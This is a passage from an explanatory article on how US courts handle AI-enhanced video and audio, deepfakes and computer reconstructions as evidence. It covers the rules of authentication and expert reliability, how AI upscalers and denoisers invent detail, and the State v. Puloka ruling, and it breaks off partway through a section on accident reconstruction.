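# AI-enhanced, reconstructed and AI-generated evidence in court

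## How courts admit evidence, and where AI-made material fits

AI evidence is material that an artificial-intelligence system has produced or altered and that a party puts before a court. It includes phone videos sharpened by software, computer animations of accidents, facial-recognition matches, and fabricated recordings that someone passes off as genuine. Judges in the United States apply the ordinary law of evidence to it and have no separate code. In federal courts, that law is the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since July 1975 according to the historical note in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). Most states have written similar rules. The judge decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see it. The jury then decides how far to believe it, which lawyers call its weight. The party who offers the item is its proponent, and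 the party who resists it is the opponent.

Knowing that AI helped make an exhibit does not tell a judge what to do with it, as three hypothetical trials show. In the first, the defence plays a phone video of a shooting that a technician has sharpened with an AI program. A real camera filmed a real event, so the doubt concerns only the added detail, because the program may have guessed at the shape that now looks like a gun. In the second, an engineer shows an animated car crash. Everyone in court knows that no camera recorded the crash, so the questions are whether the speeds and angles come from measurements or from the engineer's assumptions, and whether jurors will watch the animation as if it were footage. In the third, a plaintiff plays a voicemail in which the defendant seems to make a threat. The sound is clear and the words would matter a great deal to the case, but the defendant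 never spoke them, because the plaintiff cloned the voice on a laptop.

### An ordinary video on its way to the jury

The existing tests for admitting evidence are easiest to understand with a video that involves no AI. Suppose a shopkeeper films a street fight on a phone, and the prosecution wants to play the video at an assault trial.

The video must first be relevant. Under Rule 401, it is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and the judge decides this without deciding whether the video is convincing. Relevance often depends on another fact. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead*, reprints a 1972 example from the drafters of the federal rules, in which a letter that purports to come from Y proves nothing about what Y admitted unless Y wrote or authorised it. Similarly, the shopkeeper's video proves nothing about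 this assault if it shows a different fight.

Authentication deals with that further fact. Rule 901(a), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an exhibit is what its proponent says it is. The first example listed under the rule is testimony from a witness with knowledge, which the shopkeeper can supply by saying, "I filmed this, and this is what I saw." The judge checks only that a reasonable jury could accept that testimony, and the jury decides whether the video is genuine.

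Authentication depends on what the proponent claims an item is, so a synthetic image can be authentic. In some child-exploitation prosecutions, the government offers AI-generated images and describes them as AI-generated. Because the images are what the prosecutor says they are, the defence has no basis to object under the authentication rule.

The tests for expert methods apply only if someone uses specialised knowledge to analyse the video, for instance to estimate a runner's speed or compare a blurred face with a photograph. Under Rule 702, the proponent must show the judge that the expert's opinion will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable principles and methods and applied them reliably to the case. The reliability requirement comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court interpreted an older,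 shorter version of Rule 702 and told federal judges to examine the method itself by asking whether anyone has tested it, what its error rate is, and whether other specialists have reviewed it. The rulemakers added the requirement to the rule's text in 2000. Some states, including Washington and New York, keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which the judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. AI-enhanced video can fail such a test even when the original recording would meet every requirement for admission, as a Washington trial judge held in *State v. Puloka* (2024).

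However, Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a witness who is not an expert presents a machine's output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition system and has no idea how it works. The witness gives no expert opinion, but the output is the kind of conclusion an expert would have to defend. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules and is chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, has written a draft Rule 707 to close this gap but has not yet decided whether to go ahead with it.

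Authentication does not fill the gap either. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can authenticate a computer's output by showing that the process or system behind it "produces an accurate result". In some cases, the proponent can file a certificate in place of a witness. Such a certificate can establish that a particular system issued a particular printout, but not that the system was right. The rule's wording about accuracy obscures this distinction, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the complaint that the rule conflates authentication with reliability. The committee considers reliability significantly harder to establish than authenticity. AI output that meets the reliability standard will also meet the authenticity standard, but not the reverse.

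The judge may still exclude relevant, authentic evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Because the danger must "substantially" outweigh that value, the rule favours admission. A party might object that footage of a street fight is gory, or that an animation of a crash looks more certain than the data behind it. The rule also applies to evidence offered to challenge the other side's evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. The trial judge excluded the demonstration, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision because the defence had made no effort to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case.

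Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside court and that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. If a video of a fight records a bystander shouting "he's got a knife", the shout is a statement but the pictures are not. The judge must decide whether an exception covers the shout, such as the one for words blurted out under the stress of a startling event. AI output fits the hearsay rule badly because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and, as Furman points out, nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee has therefore treated unreliable AI output as a problem of expert method and has not changed the hearsay rule.

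The last requirement applies only in criminal trials and protects only the accused. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to confront the prosecution's witnesses, and the judge decides, as a question of law, whether an exhibit would let the prosecution use an absent witness's testimony. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the prosecution's expert relied on a drug test performed by another analyst and told the jury what that analyst had reported. The Supreme Court held that such disclosure violates the right. Lower courts have since divided over whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing its contents to the jury. Most courts in the committee's survey have said no. If an analyst runs an AI face comparison and writes it up for trial, the defence has a strong argument that the analyst must appear. The confrontation cases help the defence much less with the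 program that made the comparison, which cannot appear as a witness.

### The two standards in Rule 104

Most of these gates depend on disputed facts, and Rule 104 sets how sure the judge has to be about them. It contains two standards. Lawyers reasonably describe them as higher and lower, but the better way to tell them apart is by who has to be persuaded.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge must find the fact by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, as the Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). This standard covers expert reliability and the hearsay exceptions. Under Rule 104(b), the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury *could* find the fact more likely than not. In the leading case, *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), prosecutors in a trial over stolen videotapes wanted to show that the defendant had earlier sold stolen televisions. The trial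 judge did not have to be convinced that the televisions were stolen, as long as a jury could reasonably conclude that they were. Authentication falls under this lower standard. North Dakota Courts' explanatory note to the state's version of Rule 901 calls authentication "merely a preliminary question of conditional relevancy".

In an example from the committee's May 2026 minutes, a party offers a video and the opponent produces real grounds for thinking it is a deepfake. The proponent responds with a witness who "recognizes" the people on screen. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, told the members that this testimony is enough under current law for the video to go to the jury, but would not be enough if the judge had to find the video genuine by a preponderance of the evidence.

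Suppose the opponent's evidence leaves the judge thinking there is a 40 per cent chance that the video is genuine. The witness would recognise a friend's face in a genuine video, and about as readily in a competent fake, since a fake is made to show the right face. Testimony that is equally likely either way should not change the estimate, so it stays at 40 per cent, which is below one half, and the video fails the higher standard. The video passes the lower standard because that standard does not depend on the judge's own estimate, and another reasonable person might think less of the opponent's evidence, start at 60 per cent and stay there. The shopkeeper's testimony about the street fight is much stronger evidence than this kind of recognition, because the shopkeeper watched the fight and can compare the film with the memory.

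The case for the lower standard assumes that jurors can tell whether evidence is genuine. The comment on Minnesota's Rule 104, published by the Minnesota Legislature, warns that judges who decided such facts themselves would "severely limit the fact finding function of the jury". The corresponding note from North Dakota Courts adds that letting the jury see the item first can do little harm, since jurors who find the condition unmet will probably disregard the item. That is plausible for a forged letter, which jurors can disregard once they conclude that Y never wrote it. But Furman doubted at the May meeting that jurors could identify a deepfake when all they had to go on was a witness who recognised the faces.

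Others at the meeting were not persuaded. One member said forgeries have always been hard to detect and that trial judges have ample experience with them under existing rules. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, made a similar point about photoshopped and edited evidence. Matthewman, the chief magistrate judge of the federal court for southern Florida, by contrast, wants new rules and procedures for challenges to AI evidence. The committee is holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) that would apply the higher standard to some of these disputes.

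If the judge admits the evidence, the opponent may still present evidence to the jury that it is fake. Furman compared this to a confession that the defence says the police coerced. The judge rules on admissibility first, and if the confession is admitted, the defendant may still argue coercion to the jury. The same doubt can therefore come up twice in one trial, first over admissibility and then over weight.

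Judges sometimes treat questions of admissibility as questions of weight. Many federal courts used to leave the reliability of an expert's method to the jury, and in 2023 the rulemakers wrote the preponderance standard into the text of Rule 702 to stop them. The committee has now proposed making that standard the general default in Rule 104(a) and dropping the idea of "conditional" relevance from Rule 104(b), on the ground that all relevance depends on some further fact. The public has until 15 February 2027 to comment, according to the U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The standard for authentication should stay the same, because the new default would apply only where no other rule provides otherwise, and Rule 901(a), which the proposal does not change, has its own lower standard. Rule 901(a) would still, a little awkwardly,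 use the phrase "sufficient to support a finding", which the committee proposes to remove from Rule 104(b) as confusing.

### Sorting AI material

Which admissibility requirement matters for a given item depends mostly on two questions. One is whether the proponent acknowledges that AI was used to create or alter it. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) organises the field around this distinction, and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which advises state judges, bases its guidance on it. In NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a short checklist for use on the bench, the standard example is a photograph or sound recording whose enhancement the proponent has disclosed.

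Sources agree less on what counts as unacknowledged AI evidence. Thomson Reuters describes it as material that AI made or manipulated and that a party presents as authentic, such as a deepfake video or an invented receipt. The NCSC defines it more loosely, as an item that one party offers and another challenges on grounds that suggest AI. This definition includes a genuine recording if someone plausibly claims that AI made or altered it. It is more useful for a judge, who does not know when ruling whether the item is fake. It also allows for honest mistakes, since a party may offer a fabricated file received from someone else and fully believe it is authentic.

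Courts also ask whether the proponent offers the item as proof or only as illustration. If an engineer says that an animation itself shows how the cars moved, because software calculated their paths from the skid marks, the animation is offered as proof and the calculation must satisfy Rule 702 or its state equivalent. If the engineer explains an opinion in words and uses the animation to help the jury picture it, the animation is an illustrative aid. Since December 2024, federal Rule 107 has governed such aids, which are not evidence and which jurors ordinarily may not take into the jury room. The same file can be used either way, so a judge has to find out which use the proponent intends before choosing a test.

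| Material | Does the proponent acknowledge the AI? | Proof or illustration? | What the judge mainly has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI enhancement of a real recording | Usually | Proof | Whether the method is reliable or adds detail that the camera never captured (Rule 702, *Daubert* or *Frye*) |
| Reconstruction of an event | Yes | Either | For proof, whether the data and method are sound; for illustration, whether it fairly matches the testimony and will not mislead |
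| Avatar of a dead victim at sentencing | Yes | Strictly neither | Whether it is a fair way to tell the court about the harm done |
| AI analysis, such as a face match | Yes | Proof | Whether the system is reliable, and who can explain it |
| Deepfake | No | Proof, under a false description | Whether the item is authentic (Rule 901(a)) |

The avatar fits the rules of evidence worst because it is used at sentencing, after a conviction. A family that has software speak in a dead relative's likeness is making a victim impact statement, an account of the harm the crime did, rather than trying to prove who committed it. The Federal Rules of Evidence largely do not apply at sentencing, so most of the usual tests for admitting evidence are absent, and the safeguards have to come from sentencing law and the judge's discretion.

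An item can also change rows depending on what its proponent discloses, even if the file stays the same. If the plaintiff with the cloned voicemail had said at the outset that software made the voice so the jury could hear a threat the plaintiff remembered, the clone would be an acknowledged recreation. It would probably fail under Rule 403, but no one would be deceiving the court. An enhanced video moves the other way when its proponent doesn't disclose the enhancement. The opponent then has no reason to question the method, and the video may go to the jury on the word of a witness who says it shows what happened. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* advises judges to establish first which type they have, because each calls for different inquiries.

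Many civil-law countries have few of these admissibility rules. Section 286 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure leaves judges free to decide, from the hearing and the evidence as a whole, whether a factual claim is true. French criminal courts likewise accept most forms of proof and decide by the judge's inner conviction. Courts in these systems would usually admit an over-sharpened video, and the lawyers would then argue about how far to trust it. An American judge would consider the invented detail under *Daubert* or *Frye* when deciding whether to admit the video, whereas here it is a reason to give the video little weight. Section 286 also requires judges to give reasons for their conclusion, so a party who loses because of a doubtful enhancement can at least challenge that reasoning.

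## AI enhancement of video, images and sound

Before a court can exclude invented detail or give it less weight, someone has to work out which details the software invented. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members examine recordings for US law-enforcement agencies, publishes guidance that many forensic analysts follow. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) defines enhancement as any deliberate alteration intended to improve an image's appearance. This covers both adjusting the brightness and using a neural network to redraw a face, although only the network uses information from outside the recording.

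### Brightening and ordinary resizing

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a black-and-white image, each pixel is a number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. To brighten a dark frame, software might add 40 to every number, so that 50 becomes 90. Shapes in the shadows become easier to see, and the opposing party can check the result by repeating the addition. This can erase some detail in bright areas, where 220 and 250 both become 255, but it adds none.

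Enlarging an image requires extra pixels, whose values software estimates by interpolation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 100 and 200, and the software must fill a new one halfway between them. The nearest-neighbour method copies one of the two. Bilinear interpolation averages the four closest recorded pixels, giving more weight to closer ones, and would typically produce 150 here. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen recorded pixels and makes smoother transitions. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) explains that nearest neighbour can give a round tyre jagged edges, while the other two methods can blur an edge or leave a faint halo. None of the three adds detail that the camera missed, so an unreadable licence plate remains unreadable when enlarged.

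Enlarging a 480 by 270 pixel frame fourfold in each dimension produces a frame of 1,920 by 1,080. The pixel count rises from 129,600 to 2,073,600, so 15 of every 16 pixels are estimates. The proportion is the same for bicubic scaling, so it does not prove that an AI-enhanced video is mostly invention, although lawyers sometimes cite it as proof. The important difference is that bicubic scaling calculates its estimates from nearby pixels in the frame, while AI software also uses patterns learned from other images.

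### How a trained upscaler adds detail

Many different sharp images could produce the same blurry one. For example, a low-resolution camera might record a single pixel of value 150 where a higher-resolution camera would have recorded sixteen pixels. Those sixteen could all have a value of 150, or eight could be 100 and eight 200, which can be arranged in 12,870 different patterns with the same average. The neighbouring pixels make some patterns more likely than others, but they seldom rule out all but one.

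A trained upscaler picks among these possibilities using what it has learned from other pictures. Its developers make a small, degraded copy of each image in a large collection of sharp ones. The network enlarges each copy, and a training program compares the result with the sharp original and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Over many rounds, the network learns which fine patterns usually go with which blurry ones. When a lawyer's expert later runs it on a phone video, there is no sharp original to compare the result with. The network produces detail that is typical of its training images, and it may also change the pixels that the camera recorded.

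Networks trained only to minimise error tend to produce soft-looking pictures, because the safest estimate is an average of the possible values. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 (the edge of a gun barrel) or 100 (a pale sleeve), an estimate of 50 is always off by 50, so its average squared error is 2,500. A network that outputs either 0 or 100 draws a crisp edge, but it is off by 100 half the time, which doubles the average squared error to 5,000. Regev Cohen and colleagues proved a related and much more general result in 2024. Resch summarises it in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, as showing that a restoration with perfect realism must have at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

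Many modern upscalers are designed to produce realistic images, since most customers want a picture that looks good. Some developers train a second network to distinguish real photographs from the upscaler's output, and adjust the upscaler until the second network often can't tell the difference. Other tools, called diffusion models, begin with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the blurry image. Because of the random start, two runs on the same frame can give different details.

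Researchers have found that the usual measures of image quality are poor at detecting the resulting errors, which they call hallucinations. *Hallucination Score* (2025), from the University of Waterloo and Samsung, found that the outputs of leading upscalers, including SeeSR and PASD, often contained significant hallucinations. People could identify these, but four standard quality measures often gave the wrong picture the better score. *VHA* (2026) describes a more direct test. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, writes one set of questions and answers from the true sharp image and another from the upscaled image, then answers each set of questions using both images. If the upscaled image shows a man in glasses and the true image does not, the answers differ. The resulting scores correlated highly with human judgments of hallucination. Because the test requires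 the true sharp image, which nobody has in court, a laboratory can use it to measure how often a tool errs but not to check the disputed exhibit.

Enhancing faces is particularly risky because a network trained on faces can turn a few blurred pixels into a realistic face that belongs to someone else. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, shows this with a face-restoration program called GFP-GAN. In one example, a facial-recognition system searched for a face from a security camera and returned the right person's mugshot, though with a low score. After AI sharpening, the same search no longer returned the right person. The program had changed the apparent shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the eyes. The example shows that sharpening can make a picture clearer to a human viewer but less like the person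 in it. It is only one example and gives no error rate, and the document notes that there is no known research on how far investigators use such tools with facial recognition.

In a low-resolution image of a licence plate, an 8 and a B may differ by a pixel or two. An enhancement network trained mostly on readable plates will tend to produce a readable character, and the viewer cannot tell from the result that the other character was nearly as likely.

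### Frames between frames

A frame interpolator adds frames to a video, much as an upscaler adds pixels to an image. If an expert converts a video from 30 frames a second to 120 to slow it down, three of every four frames in the result are synthetic. Older players repeat each frame or fade one into the next. A trained interpolator estimates how each part of the picture moved between two recorded frames, places it a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way along in the new frames, and fills in the background that the moving object has uncovered.

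Frame interpolation works well for a car rolling steadily down a road, but badly for anything that starts and finishes within the thirtieth of a second between recorded frames. If a hand is at someone's waist in one frame and again in the next, the software will normally show it staying there, even if it twitched towards a pocket in between. The software can also make an event look longer than it was. If a muzzle flash appears in a single recorded frame, the software may fade it in over the three synthetic frames before and out over the three after, so one frame of flash becomes seven, which could matter a lot in a dispute over who fired first.

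Ordinary phone video already contains some prediction. To save space, a phone stores some frames whole and describes the others by how they differ from earlier or later ones. The phone calculates those differences while recording the real scene and stores corrections to its predictions, but an AI interpolator has nothing to correct its predictions against. A forensic analyst can also inspect an original file to see which frames the phone stored whole, which is difficult or impossible after AI processing.

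### Speech

A sound recording is also a list of numbers, called samples. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, the recorder stores 16,000 samples every second. With older methods, an analyst might filter out a refrigerator's hum, or measure the background noise during a pause and subtract a similar amount from the rest of the recording. This can damage speech, but the output is calculated from the recording with a formula, and another analyst can repeat the calculation.

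Trained denoisers come in two main kinds. Discriminative models learn to predict the clean signal directly, often by estimating how much to reduce each frequency at each moment. Generative models learn what clean speech generally sounds like and produce new speech to fit the noisy input. In one design, the software converts the recording into codes for short pieces of sound, predicts the corresponding codes for clean speech, and generates speech from them. If a passing lorry drowned out the end of a word, the model can supply a plausible ending.

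Gap-filling software goes further, adding sound where the recording has none. Drawing a smooth curve between the samples on either side is usually enough to repair a click lasting a thousandth of a second. But a 0.2-second gap, long enough for a short word, requires 3,200 invented samples at 16 kHz. If a suspect says "I did", the signal drops out, and it returns with "take the money", the missing word might be "not". A model trained to fill gaps has only the surrounding speech and patterns learned from other speech to work from, and neither can establish what this suspect said.

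Engineers who build generative denoisers know that these models can alter what a speaker said or make the voice sound like someone else's (*PASE*, 2025). Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026), in *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*, describe dropped speech sounds and shifts in the speaker's identity that ordinary quality scores often miss. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each piece of sound it generated, and found that low confidence was a good sign of an error. An expert could give a court a similar record of doubtful passages, but it would omit errors that the model made with high confidence.

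Human listeners may not notice the errors either. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) describes a competition in which listeners preferred some generative systems to the top discriminative system. But the listeners rated only the overall quality of each sample, without the true recording for comparison. A sample with a wrong word in a natural voice could therefore score well, and the organisers concluded that future listening tests should also check the words and the speaker. They also saw signs that the performance of generative models depends on the language spoken. Most of the training data was English, so a court should be wary of relying on a tool's test results in English when the speaker on the recording used another language.

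The published tests probably make the tools look safer than they would be in a criminal case. *PASE* notes that most evaluations that check for changed words use fairly clean audio, on which the models tend to do well, but lawyers want to enhance recordings such as those from a hidden microphone in a noisy car. The technology is improving. *StuPASE* (Rong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports high-quality speech with few hallucinations even under difficult conditions, though it still calls combining the two a challenge for the field.

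Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician who studies covert recordings, has long argued that enhancement can make indistinct speech more pleasant to hear, and listeners more confident, without helping them identify the words correctly. In experiments, Fraser and colleagues played listeners a disputed emergency call from a New Zealand murder case. Listeners who heard it without guidance did not report the alleged confession, but many did after the experimenters suggested the words. The experiments did not involve AI, but a generative denoiser that turns a mumble into a clear but wrong word also suggests that word to listeners, and jurors who have heard it may then hear the same word in the original recording.

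### *State v. Puloka*

The leading US ruling on AI enhancement came from a trial court in King County, Washington, on 29 March 2024. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with murdering three people in a 2021 shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington. Puloka said he had tried to calm a confrontation and then fired in self-defence, killing his opponent and, by accident, two bystanders. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the video on Snapchat. The original video was already in evidence, and the defence also wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version.

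The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had enhanced seven videos with AI, according to KING 5's local television report *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*. For the phone video, Racherbaeumer used Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaler, and then Adobe Premiere Pro, an ordinary editing program. Racherbaeumer had been a videographer and filmmaker since 1993 and acknowledged having no forensic training. When testifying about Topaz, Racherbaeumer did not know what videos the developers had trained the models on or whether the models used generative AI, and agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*.

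Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had appeared in court about 300 times in ten years, about half of them for the defence, testified for the prosecution. Fredericks said that the software had produced about sixteen times as many pixels as the original (four times as many in each dimension), changed the shape and colour of objects, and removed information as well as adding it. Fredericks contrasted this with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which analysts have used for decades and can reproduce in several programs. The changes of shape and colour were stronger evidence against the exhibit than the pixel count, since bicubic scaling to the same size would also have multiplied the pixels by sixteen.

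Under the *Frye* test, the result depended heavily on which scientific community had to accept the method. Quimbee's *State v. Puloka* reports the defence's argument that video producers generally accept the tool. The claim was reasonable, and *Artificial . . . evidence?*, a commentary by the law firm Duane Morris, describes Topaz as widely used in cinematography. Judge Leroy McCullough decided instead that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. This seems right, because filmmakers accept an upscaler if the picture looks good, but the jury needed to know whether the shapes in it were really there.

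McCullough then found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had produced no appellate decision approving AI-enhanced video and no publication supporting its use at trial. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes two further grounds for excluding the exhibit. It failed Washington's Rule 702 because it was not reliable expert evidence, and Rule 403, the balancing rule, because it "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and relied on opaque methods to show what the model predicted. McCullough also feared a long trial within a trial about the software and a "muddling of eyewitness testimony" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024).

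After the court excluded the enhanced video, the defence still had the original, and its other expert could base testimony on it. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June. No one can know whether the enhanced version would have changed the verdict.

*Puloka* is a trial-court ruling and binds no other judge. It also rests on a weak presentation by the proponent, whose expert could not explain the tool and had no validation tests. Judge McCullough did not decide that AI enhancement can never be admissible, and a better-prepared expert might bring a stronger case. Another analyst may be able to reproduce the output if the expert fixes the software version, the settings and the random starting point. This would answer only part of the reproducibility objection, because reproducible output can still be wrong, for example if the program adds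 the same nonexistent gun every time.

### Other rulings on enhanced recordings

Resch reported that, as of December 2025, no published US decision had approved generative AI-enhanced video as trial evidence and no appeals court had reversed the ruling in *Puloka*. Trial judges often rule orally or in unpublished orders, so some may have admitted such video in rulings that are hard to find. University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025) says that more than 80 per cent of US court cases involve some video evidence and that courts lack clear guidelines for it.

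Judges have admitted conventionally enhanced evidence for decades. In *Commonwealth v. Auker* (1996), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court approved testimony from a Chevrolet representative who had used enhanced images to identify a vehicle's make and model. In *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates. SWGDE cites both cases as legal support for enhancement but does not describe either as involving AI.

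The reasoning in *Fisher* may not apply to AI enhancement. The best evidence rule generally requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the original. Rule 1003 usually lets the party use a duplicate, which Rule 1001(e) defines as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". A brightened still can meet that definition, but Resch argues that a generative upscaler's output cannot, because the software adds detail and discards some of what the camera recorded. On that view the output is a reconstruction, and the party offering it has to justify the method. This argument is persuasive, but an objection only that the output is not a duplicate may fail if that party also produces the original file. The opponent does better to challenge the reliability of the method, as the prosecution did in *Puloka*.

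Conventional enlargement can also mislead. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates* (2004), a New Jersey malpractice case, the trial court let jurors see greatly magnified medical films. According to SWGDE, experts on both sides had trouble interpreting the enlargements, which blurred features that looked sharp in the originals. A court later found that the magnification had distorted the content and that the jury should not have seen the enlargements.

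The best-known dispute over resizing was at the 2021 Wisconsin trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, whom prosecutors charged with killing two men during unrest in Kenosha. While cross-examining Rittenhouse, a prosecutor tried to enlarge a video on an iPad by pinching the screen. The defence objected that nobody had explained how the iPad filled in the extra pixels, a process called interpolation, and the judge sustained the objection. According to SWGDE, the prosecution could use the enlarged picture only if it could explain the interpolation. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse.

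It was fair to ask what the iPad was doing, but a judge who accepted only recorded pixels would have to exclude most video. Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* points out that any screen with a different resolution from the recording must estimate pixels. The courtroom television may do so even when nobody zooms in. A more useful question is whether a known formula made the estimates from the recording or a neural network added patterns learned from other images.

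### What forensic guidance permits

Conventional image processing has a long history in court. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* traces the legal use of photography and its associated processes back to 1839 and notes that many of these processes have digital counterparts. For resizing, SWGDE's 2022 guidance recommends nearest neighbour when the exact recorded detail matters, as in taking measurements or examining a small object such as a weapon in someone's hand. Bilinear and bicubic methods may better show the natural shape of larger objects. The guidance also advises analysts to prefer even steps such as 200 per cent and to take care when enlarging by more than a factor of four, because each recorded pixel then has a large influence on the result. At a factor of ten, for example, one pixel can become a hundred.

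The same guidance advises analysts to prepare enlargements before trial, at a known magnification, and to bring the original for comparison. The prosecutor in the Rittenhouse trial might have avoided the argument over the iPad by doing this. The courtroom display still needs checking, because it may resize the picture again.

SWGDE's guidance on machine-learning methods is less definite than some accounts of *Puloka* suggest. Fredericks testified that the group had cautioned against using tools like Topaz in forensic casework. The 2022 text does not prohibit novel methods, but it advises practitioners to use them cautiously because it can be hard to identify what the software did and repeat it accurately. An earlier overview, SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, expressly takes no position on using AI to process evidence. The resizing guidance was still on SWGDE's list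 of current documents in August 2026. An expert who used an AI upscaler would not be breaking an SWGDE rule, but could not claim that SWGDE endorses the tool.

The NIST document on faces is stricter about the conclusion an examiner draws. It permits generative processing before a facial-recognition search, with "extreme caution", but the examiner must use the original image to decide whether a candidate is a possible match. Investigators can therefore use the sharpened face to find a lead but not to confirm it. This is sensible because a false lead wastes time and can bring an innocent person under suspicion, and comparison with the original gives the examiner a chance to catch it.

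### Could a better-prepared proponent succeed?

A future defence expert might do what the defence in *Puloka* did not, by playing the original beside the enhanced version, disclosing the software version and every setting, and testing the tool on footage where the answer is known. The strongest argument for admission would then be that software may interpret blurred video more accurately than jurors can. The blurred image of an object in a hand may contain faint cues that distinguish a gun from a phone, and a well-trained network might detect cues that an untrained person would miss. Excluding its output could then deprive the jury of useful evidence.

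Jurors who see the original can tell whether the software changed a red jacket to brown, but they cannot use it to check the disputed object, because the original is blurry there, which is why someone enhanced it. Disclosing the settings lets the opponent run the tool again, look for differences between runs, and ask why the expert chose this version if the expert tried several, but it does not show that the added detail is correct.

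Validation could show, at least in part, how strongly an enhanced image supports the claim that someone held a gun. The expert could use the same model of phone that recorded the original to film people holding guns and phones at the same distance and in similar light, then enhance the clips. Suppose the software draws a gun in 90 of 100 clips that contain one, and in 30 of 100 clips that contain a phone. A gun is then three times as likely to appear in the enhanced exhibit if the object was a gun than if it was a phone. A juror who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of a gun at 75 per cent. The enhanced exhibit is therefore real evidence, but a crisp picture of a gun looks far more certain than that.

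Small tests would not be enough. If the software makes no mistakes in 20 clips, its true error rate could still be about 14 per cent, since a tool with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. With no mistakes in 100 clips, the true rate could still be 3 per cent by the same standard. These figures assume that the test clips resemble the exhibit. If Snapchat compressed the exhibit, for example, the test clips must have gone through the same compression. A software update may also require new tests. Resch says that no public forensic studies establish error rates for consumer upscalers.

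If the method tests well, the expert might do better to give the jury an opinion instead of an enhanced image. The expert could say that the recorded pixels fit a gun better than a phone, explain how often the method is wrong, and face cross-examination on both points. The jury would learn what the software extracted from the blur without seeing a picture that looks like a recording of a gun. The judge would still have to apply *Daubert* or *Frye* to the method.

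Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI-enhanced video as a visual aid, like a reconstruction of how an accident might have happened. That could work when a witness has already described the detail the video shows. If someone testifies to seeing a gun, a clearly labelled clip could help the jury picture it, although it might also make the witness seem more reliable than the original video warrants. If nobody saw the gun and it appears only in the enhanced version, the clip is the only evidence of it, and the party offering it should have to defend the enhancement method even if the clip is called an aid.

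## Computer reconstructions of events

The accident reconstructions that Calo compared with enhanced video usually depict something no camera recorded. An engineer collects the evidence the event left behind, works out how the people or vehicles probably moved, and uses software to draw the result. Some of the picture comes from measurement, some comes from calculation, and the rest is the maker's assumption. All of it looks equally reliable, so the opposing party has to find out which parts are which.

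### From the scene to the screen

Suppose a car skids and hits a cyclist at a junction. Investigators scan the road with a laser, which records the positions of millions of points on the surrounding surfaces. They photograph the damage and measure the skid marks. They may also download data from the car's event data recorder, which stores speed and braking for the last few seconds before a crash. Witnesses supply other facts, such as which side the cyclist came from.

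The engineer then calculates the motion. If a car skids to a stop on a level road, its speed at the start of the skid is roughly √(2μgd), where μ is the friction between tyre and road, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and d is the length of the skid. A 30-metre skid with a friction value of 0.7 gives 20.3 metres per second, or 73 km/h. The engineer measured the length, but may have taken the friction value from a published range for dry asphalt. Values of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 68 and 78 km/h. The picture can show only one speed, but unless somebody tested that road surface, any speed in that range is consistent with the skid mark.

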